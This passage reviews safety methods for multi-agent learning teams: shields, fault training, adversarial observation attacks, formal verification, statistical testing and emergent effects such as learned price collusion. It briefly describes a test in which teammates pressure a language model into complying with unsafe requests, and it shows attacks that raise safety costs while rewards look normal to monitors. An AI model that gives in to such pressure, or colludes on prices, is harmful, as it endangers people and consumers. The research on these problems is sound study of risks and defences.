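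The result would apply to a team if a central learner observed the full state and chose the joint action, since such a team is formally a single agent with a very large number of actions. Separate learners would also have to agree on how to divide the extra cost that their experiments are allowed to add. If the starting team has a cost of 0.2, and each of two robots tries a change that would add 0.3 if the other kept to the safe policy, the team's cost reaches 0.8. It can be higher if their experiments are dangerous in combination.

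### Larger teams

A policy network normally takes inputs of a fixed size, so it cannot handle extra teammates. Du and colleagues avoid this with a graph neural network, in which each agent combines the messages from all neighbours within range into a fixed-length summary. They trained three agents to reach their goals without colliding, then tested the same policy, without further training, in teams of up to 96.

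The success rate stayed above 90%, and agents averaged fewer than five collisions each in a 200-step episode, which was better than two competing methods. However, five collisions per agent would total 480 in a team of 96. The comparison experiments had set a budget of one collision per agent per episode, and an average below five does not show that this limit still held. The floor also grew with the team, so the test probably enlarged the agents' surroundings without making them more crowded.

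A team with an ordered contract can keep its proved guarantee as it grows. In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, a new car can join at the back if it runs the same shield and starts at a speed and distance that the shield can handle. The new car's shield then provides the guarantee that the car in front of it needs.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) has a useful design for measuring how team size itself affects safety. A scripted teammate asks a language model for something unsafe. The researchers then increase the number of teammates from 1 to 4, 8 and 16, with every added teammate backing the request. They keep the rest of the task the same and count how often the model complies.

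### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together develop conventions. Suppose two pairs of robots have trained separately at identical crossings, and neither pair has ever had a collision. In one pair robot A waits a step before crossing, and in the other robot B does. If the two B robots are swapped, both robots in one new pair go immediately, and both robots in the other wait a step and then go. Both new pairs therefore collide every time both robots have to cross.

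Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that can work with teammates they have never met. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) explains that the designer controls only one agent, and the others follow simple rules or policies that no longer learn. The agent has to adapt to them within a few rounds or with no practice.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. Its algorithm uses recorded episodes to choose among several candidate policies for the designer's agent.

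1. It splits the episodes into two sets. From one set it estimates how the environment behaves and which policy, from a list of possible types, each teammate follows.
2. It uses the other set to estimate how well each candidate would satisfy the constraint. Episodes count for more if the candidate would have been likely to take the recorded actions. If the recorded robot went with probability 1/2 and the candidate would go with probability 1/4, an episode with one such choice counts half.
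3. It subtracts a margin for statistical error, which depends on the amount of data and the chosen confidence level.
4. Among the candidates that still satisfy the constraint, it returns the one with the highest estimated reward. If none does, it reports that it has no solution.

A wrong guess about a teammate's type makes the estimate noisier but not biased. A teammate that goes on learning does more damage, because the weight in step 2 multiplies, over all steps of the episode, the ratio

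$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{\text{own}} \mid s)\ \pi_{\text{mate}}(a_{\text{mate}} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{\text{own}} \mid s)\ \pi_{\text{mate}}(a_{\text{mate}} \mid s)}.$$

The teammate's policy cancels out of the weights only if it is the same in later use as in the recorded data. If the teammate has learned in between, the weights are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

In a small coordination game with three agents, the algorithm never chose an unreliable policy, while a method based only on estimated reward did so in 10% to 25% of cases. In two larger games, the algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded episodes before it regularly chose any policy. It also occasionally chose badly on small datasets when it used a looser margin that assumes roughly normal errors. In all three games, the constraint was on either the reward or agreement between the agents. Zorzi and colleagues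 mention collision avoidance as an application but did not test it.

Experiments with new human partners often measure success and satisfaction. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, found that an adaptive agent achieved higher team scores than two alternatives. Participants also rated it higher than one of the alternatives for fluency and trust. These measures would not reveal whether an agent that works smoothly with people also occasionally endangers them.

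A smaller study, *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026), did find a safety problem. A robot took one pattern of collaboration from earlier partners and reused it with 20 students in a simulated rescue. Coordination improved in the early rounds, most of all in the first, when the students did not yet know the environment. In the hardest later rounds, a different kind of rock changed the risks of clearing debris, and reusing the old way of removing heavy pieces led to safety-relevant failures, which a test that ended after the first round would have missed. The new rock probably contributed more to these failures than the new partners did.

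### Faulty teammates

A shield can cover a fault if the designer lists it among the possible outcomes, but some faults require the shield to forbid many more joint actions than others. Suppose both robots have to cross, and a robot told to go may stall instead. A stalled robot is no more dangerous than a waiting one, so the shield can allow the same joint actions as before.

Now suppose that at each step, one robot may malfunction and go when it should wait. If A goes and B is told to wait, B may go anyway, so the shield has to block this joint action. It has to block the reverse for the same reason, so the only joint action left is for both to wait. One robot may still go by mistake, but it then crosses alone, so the team is safe. However, a robot gets across only when one malfunctions. If both may malfunction in the same step, no shield can guarantee safety.

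Training can prepare teammates for faults without such restrictions, but it gives no guarantee. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two learning components to the training. A switcher decides which agent malfunctions and when, and an adversary controls that agent during the fault. The other agents learn to respond. The switcher receives a penalty $c$ for each fault, so it learns to cause faults only where they do the most damage. In a simulated traffic task, it concentrated them at junctions, entrances and exits. If $c$ is close to zero, faults can happen everywhere and the agents become too cautious.

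In that task, the method increased the reward under faults by 11% with one standard learning algorithm and by 38% with another. It also reduced the share of episodes with a collision. A competing method did about as well when the same agent was always faulty, but worse when the fault could move between agents during the test. These results are averages over three training runs.

Mguni and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the training converges to a best response to the worst faults, where "best" means earning the most reward. The proof covers learners that store their estimates in a table or use a linear formula, but not neural networks. The method does not block dangerous actions once the team is in operation.

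### Disturbed observations

An attacker may disturb only what some agents observe, without altering the agents themselves. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong tested teams trained with four constrained methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, against an attacker who knew the agents' policies. The disturbances were small and began only after training. The table gives the results for one of two attack variants in a simulated manipulation task with six agents.

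| Training method | Cost, no attack | Cost, one agent affected | Cost, three affected | Reward, no attack | Reward, three affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

Safety costs rose for every team while rewards stayed at least as high as before, so an operator who monitored only rewards would have seen no sign of a problem.

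Part of the danger comes from combinations of actions. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the expected future cost if the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its normal policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ be the rise in this cost when all affected agents depart from their normal actions, and $\Delta_i$ the rise when only agent $i$ does. The non-separable harm is

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \Delta_i.$$

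In the two-action example, suppose that both agents normally choose 0 and that the unsafe pair (1,1) has a cost of 1. The cost stays at 0 if only one agent switches to 1 but rises to 1 if both do, so all of the harm is non-separable. Non-separable harm can also be negative. If either of two robots causes a cost of 1 by blocking a corridor alone, and the cost is still 1 when both block it, the non-separable harm is −1. The definition applies equally to accidental faults, and an engineer who disturbs only one agent at a time can miss non-separable harm.

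### A bound that grows with the square

Zhu, Jiang and Kong also prove an upper bound on the harm from disturbing $m$ agents for one step:

$$2\,m^2\,\varepsilon\,L\,B, \qquad B = c_{\text{ind}}\Big(p_{\text{unsafe}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted disturbance, and $L$ measures how strongly an agent's action probabilities react to a change in its observation. $B$ is an upper bound on how much one agent's action can change the expected cost. It depends on $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, the largest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step, the discount factor $\gamma$, and a constant $c_{\text{ind}}$ for the influence of a single agent.

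The paper infers that affecting more agents may raise the cost more than disturbing each one more strongly. But an upper bound only says that harm cannot be greater than a certain amount. Going from one affected agent to three multiplies the bound by nine, while the actual rises in cost in the table grew by factors of only 1.6 to 3.2. (Under the other variant of the attack, one rise grew about 26-fold, from 0.5 to 12.9. It started so close to zero that the ratio means little.)

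The square comes from the method of proof. The affected agents' joint action probabilities shift by at most $mL\varepsilon$, and changing $m$ agents' actions changes the expected cost by at most $mB$. The proof multiplies the two limits. One can instead change the agents' policies one at a time. Each change shifts one agent's probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ and so raises the expected cost by at most $2\varepsilon L B$. After $m$ changes, the total is at most

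$$2\,m\,\varepsilon\,L\,B.$$

The same assumptions therefore give a bound that grows only in proportion to $m$. This bound allows for non-separable harm, because $B$ covers the worst that one agent's action can do in combination with any actions of the others.

### Defences

Since reward can stay normal during an attack, Zhu, Jiang and Kong suggest watching for attacks by comparing the safety cost that the team's own model predicts with the actual cost. They did not test such a monitor, which would need a cost measurement that the attacker cannot also disturb.

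Unaffected teammates can sometimes compensate, as when a driver brakes because the car ahead is swerving. The paper proves that if these teammates' actions influence the cost, some small response from them cancels a small rise in it. It does not show that trained agents will find this response.

Agents can also train on disturbed observations. *TCRL* (2026) estimates the worst safety cost that disturbances of limited size could cause and keeps this estimate within a limit during training, without simulating an attacker. The method is for a single constrained agent. For a team, the estimate would also have to cover disturbances that are harmful only in combination.

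A safety margin gives a firmer guarantee if the error has a known limit. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups flawed, inaccurate and maliciously disturbed sensing together as observation uncertainty. This grouping suits a proof based on a margin, because the proof depends only on the size of the error, whatever its cause.

Suppose the two robots on a line, which must stay at least 1 metre apart, have distance readings that may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. Each robot can subtract 1.2 metres from its reading, instead of 1, before computing its speed limit, and stop if the result is negative. With a reading of 3 metres, it may then approach at 0.9 metres per second rather than 1. The true gap is at least 2.8 metres, for which the original rule allows at least 0.9, so the original proof still applies. The robots approach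 more slowly and stay slightly farther apart as a result. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can shift the readings by half a metre, so the engineer needs evidence for the 0.2-metre limit that does not come from the same sensors.

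## Proving properties of a trained team

Once a team stops learning, its policies are fixed, and an engineer can try to prove what they will do. Closed-loop verification means proving a property of the policies and their environment running together over time. It needs the trained policies, a model of everything the environment may do, and a temporal-logic formula that states the property. A proof shows that the formula holds on every run the model allows. Unlike a shield, verification does not change the team's behaviour. If the policies are unsafe, it can at most produce an example of a run that breaks the formula.

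### Single decisions and whole runs

Most verification tools for neural networks check single decisions. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and some forbidden outputs, and the tool tries to prove that none of the inputs leads to a forbidden output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. These step-wise checks need no model of the environment and have the most mature tools. But a policy can pass at every step and still fail over a long run. For example, a robot that is allowed to drift 1 cm sideways per step can be half a metre out of its lane after 50 steps.

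For teams, Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent separately and counting the team as unsafe if any agent can break its own requirement. They do not establish when passing these checks makes the team safe. It does when the agents' requirements together imply the team constraint. In the two-action example, the requirements do not imply the constraint if both agents are allowed to choose 1.

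Closed-loop verification examines the joint run, so it would find the unsafe pair (1,1), but examining joint runs takes a lot of computation. If each of ten agents has 100 local states, the team has 100<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. Agents whose memory consists of real numbers have infinitely many states, so an algorithm has to analyze whole sets of states at once.

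### A model of agents with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, work with teams of this kind. At time $t$ the environment is in state $x^t$, and agent $i$ has a memory $h_i^t$. One step of the team is

$$o_i^t = o_i(x^t), \qquad (a_i^t, h_i^{t+1}) = r_i(o_i^t, h_i^t), \qquad x^{t+1} \in \tau(x^t, a_1^t, \dots, a_n^t).$$

Each agent makes an observation $o_i^t$, and its network $r_i$ turns the observation and the memory into an action and a new memory. The last part, $\tau$, describes the environment by giving a set of possible next states for each state and joint action, without probabilities. If a wheel may slip, the set contains both the state where it slips and the state where it does not, and the formula has to hold in both cases.

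All these functions must be piecewise linear, meaning that each consists of finitely many linear pieces. Networks built from the common unit $\max(0,u)$ meet this requirement, but the physics of most machines involves curved functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the approximation holds for the original equations only if the model accounts for the approximation error.

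### With and without a deadline

Suppose the formula concerns only the first $t$ steps. Each step adds a fixed number of variables and linear constraints, plus yes-no variables that record which linear piece applies. Checking whether any run can break the formula then means solving a finite mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can do. Verification over a bounded time is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the correct answer.

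The solver has to receive the whole formula at once, because checking the parts separately can give the wrong answer. If A crosses first on some runs and B on the others, "A first or B first" holds on every run, although neither half does. The paper's proof overlooks this case because it combines answers about the separate parts, but the theorem is true. A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. Agents with 50 switching units in total have 500 yes-no variables over ten steps, which allow about 10<sup>150</sup> combinations.

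Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying formulas with no deadline, such as "always no collision" and "eventually everyone is across", is undecidable in general. Their proof needs only one agent, which observes the full state, and an environment that only copies the agent's latest action into the next state. Earlier researchers had shown that a recurrent network, one with memory, can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a network's output will ever exceed a threshold could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Verification takes more computation with more teammates, but they do not cause the undecidability.

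The result rules out a method that works for every system, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. It also depends on numbers having unlimited precision. A real computer has finitely many memory states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle every question, but 64 memory values of 32 bits each have 2<sup>2048</sup> possible states, which is too many to search.

### Four ways to search for an answer

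Hosseini and colleagues illustrate their methods with a tiny recurrent network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and its memory $z$ starts at 0:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad z^{t} = \max(0,\ y_1 - y_2 + z^{t-1}).$$

The task is to prove that $z$ stays at or below 2.

Bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value each variable could have. Here $y_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y_2$ between 0 and 2, so $z$ is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This proves the property for the first two steps but does not settle whether it holds after the third. The method is fast, but it treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as if they were unrelated. In fact, $y_1$ can equal 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and then $y_2$ is also 1.

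A mixed-integer encoding keeps such connections. It represents each unit $v = \max(0,u)$ by a variable $\delta$, which is either 0 or 1, and the constraints

$$v \ge u, \qquad v \ge 0, \qquad v \le u + M(1-\delta), \qquad v \le M\delta,$$

where $M$ is at least as large as $u$ can get in either direction. With $\delta = 1$ they force $v = u$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $v = 0$. A solver then finds that the largest possible $z$ after three steps is 0. The two methods also work well together. The bounds show that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so $y_2$ always equals $x_1 + x_2$ and the solver can do without its yes-no variable.

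An inductive invariant can prove an "always" formula that has no deadline. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. In the example, the states with $z = 0$ form such a set, because $y_1 - y_2$ is never positive. Checking one step therefore proves that $z$ stays below 2 forever. The algorithm looks for an invariant by collecting reachable states until no new ones appear, or by starting from all states and narrowing them down. Either search may never end.

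A lasso search can disprove a claim that an event eventually happens. A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state, including the agents' memories, before the event has happened. The run could then repeat the loop forever. For example, if two robots at the crossing each wait whenever the other does, the state after one step is the same as before, so the claim that both eventually get across is false.

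The lasso algorithm printed in the paper can find loops that don't exist, because it accepts any state that the system can reach at two different times, even on different runs. Suppose a robot moves forward one cell per step and may start in cell 1 or cell 2. It can be in cell 2 at the start or after one step, so the algorithm would report that it may never reach cell 10, although it always does. Requiring both visits to be on the same run fixes the error. The error matters for the paper's pendulum experiment, which used the search with an uncertain starting position.

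### Ten time steps and four agents

The largest speed comparison used a single agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the spacecraft's tilt would be below 6 degrees after a given number of steps, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check.

| Time steps | Unrolling the network | Mixed-integer encoding alone | Encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
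| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The first two columns show earlier methods. At ten steps, the new method is three to four times as fast as the better of the two, but ten steps is a short time for a spacecraft.

Invariants can work much better when they exist. For one policy that balances a pole on a cart, with two recurrent layers of 16 units, each proof that the pole stays up forever took between 5 and 12 seconds. For another policy, with a single layer of 32 units, two of four checks ran out of time.

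The team experiments used two and four agents that have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight units. The researchers checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. They report that the first property holds and the second fails. This is impossible, because an agent that stays at a landmark also keeps returning to it, so the labels of the two formulas are probably swapped. The time bounds went up to nine steps, and the run time grew almost exponentially with the bound. Neither property concerns collisions, so the experiments measure how long it takes to verify a team but don't show that any team is safe.

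### Checking pairs instead of the whole team

Because a collision involves two agents, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) examine a team pair by pair in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*. For each pair, they work backwards from a collision to compute the relative states from which the two trained policies could lead to it. They solve the mixed-integer programs for this in advance, so the agents need only small, quick calculations during operation. They demonstrated the method on teams of up to ten agents, which form 45 pairs.

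Pairs are harder to isolate when agents also react to messages from others. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of five to seven simulated drones that communicate. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree to copy each drone's neural network. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases.
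2. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a model with finitely many states.
3. Compute the collision probability for each pair, with the behaviour of the other drones estimated from 1,000 recorded runs.
4. Add up the probabilities, as the union bound allows.

For seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, below the chosen limit of 1%, and simulations of the original networks gave 0.38%. For three drones, PRISM could analyze the whole team at once, and it gave an exact value of 0.10%, compared with a sum of 0.12%. The union bound therefore adds little overestimation in small teams. With ten drones and about 0.03% per pair, the sum would reach 1.35%, which is above the limit.

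The proof's weak points are the tree copies of the networks and the estimated model of neighbouring drones. Seven drones make 1,400 decisions in a 200-step episode, and copies that differ from the networks in 2.1% of cases would differ on about 29 of them. Farooq and Iqbal also estimate that the neighbour model adds an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs. Adding this to the 0.41% gives a total of up to 2.09%, although they write that it stays well below 1%. The proof covers only the trees in a partly estimated world, so the evidence for the real networks comes from simulation.

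### Graph networks and teams of any size

A graph neural network can serve as a policy for teams of any size, because each agent combines the messages from whatever neighbours it has. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that what an engineer can verify depends on the kind of output the network produces.

If the network gives one output for the whole graph, such as a danger score for the team, no algorithm can always decide whether some graph, of any size, leads to a given output. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle in which the player is given a set of word pairs and must choose a sequence of them, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined in order spell the same text as the second words. Sälzer and Lange construct a network that outputs 0 exactly when its input graph encodes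 a solution. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, so the graphs can be arbitrarily large.

Verification is possible if the output concerns one agent, such as its next action, and the number of neighbours is limited. A network with two layers passes messages over at most two links. If every robot has at most four neighbours, a robot's action depends on at most 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 robots, however large the team. An algorithm can go through all possible neighbourhoods of up to this size and check each as an ordinary network. A dispatcher that exchanges messages with every robot exceeds the limit, and the problem becomes undecidable again. Even with the limit, this verification covers only a single decision. Proving properties of whole runs of a swarm of unknown size takes other methods, which fall under emergent behaviour.

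### What composing agents does to complexity

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the difficulty of verification changes with the number of agents. The table gives the results it collects for systems with finitely many states.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does one agent's model satisfy a formula in CTL, a common temporal logic? | polynomial time |
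| Does a team satisfy it, given a separate model of each agent? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can some agents force an outcome if everyone observes everything (ATL)? | polynomial in the size of the joint game |
| The same with more complex goals (ATL*) | doubly exponential time |
| Can they force an outcome if each observes only part of the state and remembers everything? | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Dantas and colleagues describe the step from the first row to the second as a change in complexity class, not just a larger instance of the same problem. But the cause is still the growth in joint states. Checking ten agents takes polynomial time in the size of their joint model, which has 10<sup>20</sup> states. The engineer supplies only ten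 small models with 1,000 local states in total, and the joint model is exponentially large relative to that input. The same caution applies to the third row, because the joint game also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The last three rows concern the problem of designing a team, which involves determining whether suitable strategies exist. This is why finding shields for agents with different observations is undecidable. Once training has fixed the policies, the engineer only has to find out what they do, so the undecidability in the last row does not apply. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents. Two of these studies verify multi-agent systems, and both first merge the team into a single automaton.

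### Assuming that agents play an equilibrium

When agents belong to different owners, their policies may be secret or change often. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) verify such systems using the agents' goals instead of their policies. Each agent's goal is a temporal-logic formula, and their tool, EVE, checks whether a property holds on some or every run that can result from a Nash equilibrium.

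Suppose each robot has the goal "eventually I am across". A collision cannot happen in equilibrium, because either robot could have waited a step and then crossed alone. Nor is it an equilibrium for both to wait forever, because either robot would gain by crossing. So both robots get across safely on every equilibrium run, whatever policies they use.

EVE goes through every possible set of agents that achieve their goals. For each agent outside the set, it computes the states from which the other agents can prevent that agent from succeeding, so that the agent has no reason to deviate. It then searches these states for a run that satisfies the goals of the agents in the set. In the worst case, this takes doubly exponential time. In one benchmark, checking a property on every equilibrium took 0.08 seconds with two agents and 336 seconds with six, and exceeded the two-hour limit with seven.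 Another benchmark took 747 seconds with eight agents.

Gutierrez and colleagues also placed two robots in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each had to reach the other's corner. Checking whether a collision-free equilibrium exists took about 1 second on a 3 × 3 grid and 49 seconds on a 7 × 7 grid. The existence of such an equilibrium is a weaker result than safety in every equilibrium, because the robots might settle on one in which they collide.

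Learned agents need not be in equilibrium. Training may stop early or cycle without settling, as the price updates for cost budgets did. Agents from different equilibria can also end up on the same team, as when the robots swapped partners and collided even though every equilibrium at the crossing is safe. EVE also assumes that all agents observe the full state and that the engineer has written down their real goals. If the policies are available, it is safer to verify them directly.

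### Testing instead of proving

Testing avoids the growth in joint states. If a team fails with probability $p$ per episode, it passes $n$ independent episodes with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still let it pass with a probability of 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This formula gives the earlier result that 3,000 episodes without a failure limit the failure rate to about 0.1% with 95% confidence. It does not depend on the number of agents or the size of their networks. The platoon of 30 cars that was too large for Marabou, the tool that checks learned barrier functions, would therefore need no more episodes than a platoon of three.

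The bound needs few samples because it relies on there being no failures in the sample. Estimating an unknown rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes far more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, about 1.8 million samples are enough for 95% confidence, whatever the rate.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026) use this inequality in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They fix a situation, such as standing next to an obstacle, and estimate by sampling the share of an agent's possible memories that would lead it to choose a bad action. Most random memory values can't arise in a real run, so a trained classifier filters them out. On a small navigation task, the filter lowered the estimate from 24% to 1.4%, close to the result of a much slower exact calculation. On the largest navigation task, the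 exact calculation took more than 45 minutes, while sampling took a fraction of a second.

The stated error margins are too narrow, however. In the largest navigation task, the classifier accepted about 127,000 of a million sampled memories, and the policy misbehaved on 0.8% of those. The classifier's error rate was 1.64%. If this rate holds for the sampled memories, the classifier could have wrongly rejected 16,400 of the million. If the policy misbehaves on all of these, the true share of misbehavior is 12%, well outside the stated margin of 2.6 percentage points. The method also rates a team by its worst agent, although the failures of several agents can add up. And the estimate counts all possible memories equally, however often they occur, so it doesn't measure how often the team fails in normal use.

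The bound from 3,000 clean episodes applies to normal use as long as normal use resembles the test. Suppose that two robots collide in 5% of the episodes in which both have to cross. If both have to cross in 1% of all episodes, the overall collision rate is 0.05%, and the team has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. On a busier floor, where both have to cross in half of all episodes, robots with the same policies would collide in 2.5% of episodes. The test result holds only for those two policies and the traffic in the test. A closed-loop proof would not depend on how often the robots meet, because it covers every starting state in the model.

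## Emergent team behaviour

A closed-loop proof covers every run its model allows, but only for the formulas engineers have written down. A team can satisfy every one of these formulas and still fall into a harmful pattern that nobody thought of. Such patterns are often called emergent, a word researchers use in several incompatible ways.

### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a team's joint behaviour that nobody specified for any agent and that an engineer could not find by examining any single agent. A bug in one agent does not count. For example, a robot with a faulty map that keeps parking in a corridor will block it regardless of its teammates, and an engineer can find the fault by examining that robot.

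The definition also excludes effects that designers write into the agents, such as when separate action lists give one robot right of way at the warehouse aisle. But a pattern can be emergent even if designers intended it. For example, engineers often give the robots in a swarm simple rules meant to make them gather in a cluster. The cluster is emergent because no robot has a rule about forming one. The taxonomy *Types and Forms of Emergence* accordingly includes intentional and predictable kinds of emergence.

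Surprise is a poor test of emergence because it depends on the observer. Commuters expect the morning traffic jam, but it is still emergent because nobody could find it by examining one car.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a strict definition. Let $F(\pi)$ be true if the joint policy meets a specification, and $F(\pi_i)$ true if agent $i$ meets it by itself. Behaviour is emergent if

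$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N).$$

Two robots that never wait before crossing fit this definition, because each crosses safely alone but they collide when they cross together. Two robots that can lift a crate only together also fit it. Altmann and colleagues add that the mismatch shows that the joint behaviour is more than the sum of its parts, but this doesn't follow. For example, two robots that each draw 60 amps from a circuit that supplies 100 are fine alone but overload it together, even though their combined draw is just the sum of the two.

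Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, call a property emergent if it holds in every swarm above some size. This definition includes patterns that appear only in large swarms, but it also includes a speed limit that each robot obeys by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes an even looser use of the word, which can cover skills of a single agent, such as tool use, that develop because other agents are present.

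A practical test for the strict sense is to freeze the agents' policies and move each agent into other teams. If the pattern appears in every team that one agent joins, that agent is the cause. If it follows none of them, the combination of agents caused it. The table applies this test to some hard cases.

| Case | Does it follow one agent? | Emergent in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots learn that A crosses first | no | yes |
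| An engineer programs B to let A cross first | yes, B still gives way | no |
| Cars queue behind a broken-down car | yes | no |
| Dense traffic jams although every car works | no | yes |
| Sellers program their software to charge an agreed price | yes | no |
| Separate pricing programs learn to charge high prices | mostly no | yes |

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a real case of programmed agreement, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to implement them. An investigator could find such a pricing rule in one seller's program. Prices that agents learn are harder to classify, and economists have studied them in detail.

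### Prices that rise without an agreement

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the best-known experiment in 2020. Two simulated sellers each choose one of 15 prices per round, using a learning method called Q-learning. Each seller has a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two could have charged in the previous round. Each row contains an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible next price. The sellers try random prices less and less often as training goes on. They exchange no messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

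If each seller charged its best price against the other in a single round, both would charge the Nash price, $p^{N} \approx 1.47$. A monopolist would charge $p^{M} \approx 1.93$. The collusion index locates the average price $\bar p$ between the two:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\bar p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}}.$$

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market. The index averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. They then froze the policies and randomly matched sellers from different pairs. Across 2,000 new matches, the index fell to 0.13, or a price of about 1.53. The drop was just as large when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Most of the price rise therefore depended on sellers being matched with their training partners, and testing them only with those partners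 would not have revealed this.

Calvano and colleagues had already seen a similar drop in profits when they re-matched sellers that kept learning. Those profits partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands more rounds.

Economists disagree about what keeps the prices high. Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut for a round. The other cut its price too, and then both returned to their old prices, which Calvano and colleagues interpreted as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also saw prices return in 98% of pairs, but they doubt that this shows punishment. Forcing one seller to raise its price led the other to cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the frozen policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so the return was not a specific response to undercutting.

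Those two findings do not rule out punishment, however. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price after any round in which both charged the monopoly price or both charged the Nash price, and charge the Nash price after any other round. They too would respond to a price rise with a price war, and they would return to the monopoly price from every starting point within two rounds. Yet this rule deters undercutting, because in this market a seller that undercut would gain about 0.07 in one round and lose about 0.11 in the next.

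The sellers' incentives are better evidence. In 92% of pairs, undercutting for one round was unprofitable. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each seller's best long-run plan against a partner whose policy was held fixed, that plan earned 17.5% more on average than the learned policy. If punishment were effective, no plan would earn more than the learned policy. Prices seem to stay high because the sellers stop experimenting before they discover more profitable plans.

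The effect also depends on the set-up. With 200 possible prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, the index was only 0.23. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude, and finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing. But *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtains high prices without Q-learning, using much simpler programs that estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the best price for that estimate.

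*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field evidence from a study of German petrol stations. Where two firms competed locally, their margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with the effect coming from the combination of both firms' software.

### The missing formula

Verification tools check only properties that someone has written down as formulas, so they cannot check for harmful patterns of behaviour that nobody has imagined.

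Engineers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the harm instead of the pattern that leads to it. For example, the requirement "No two robots ever collide" covers every kind of collision, including those nobody has foreseen. *AERoS* (2023), an assurance process for robot swarms, starts from safety requirements for the behaviour of the whole swarm. Engineers then test or prove that the swarm's algorithm meets them, and use the results as evidence in a safety argument.

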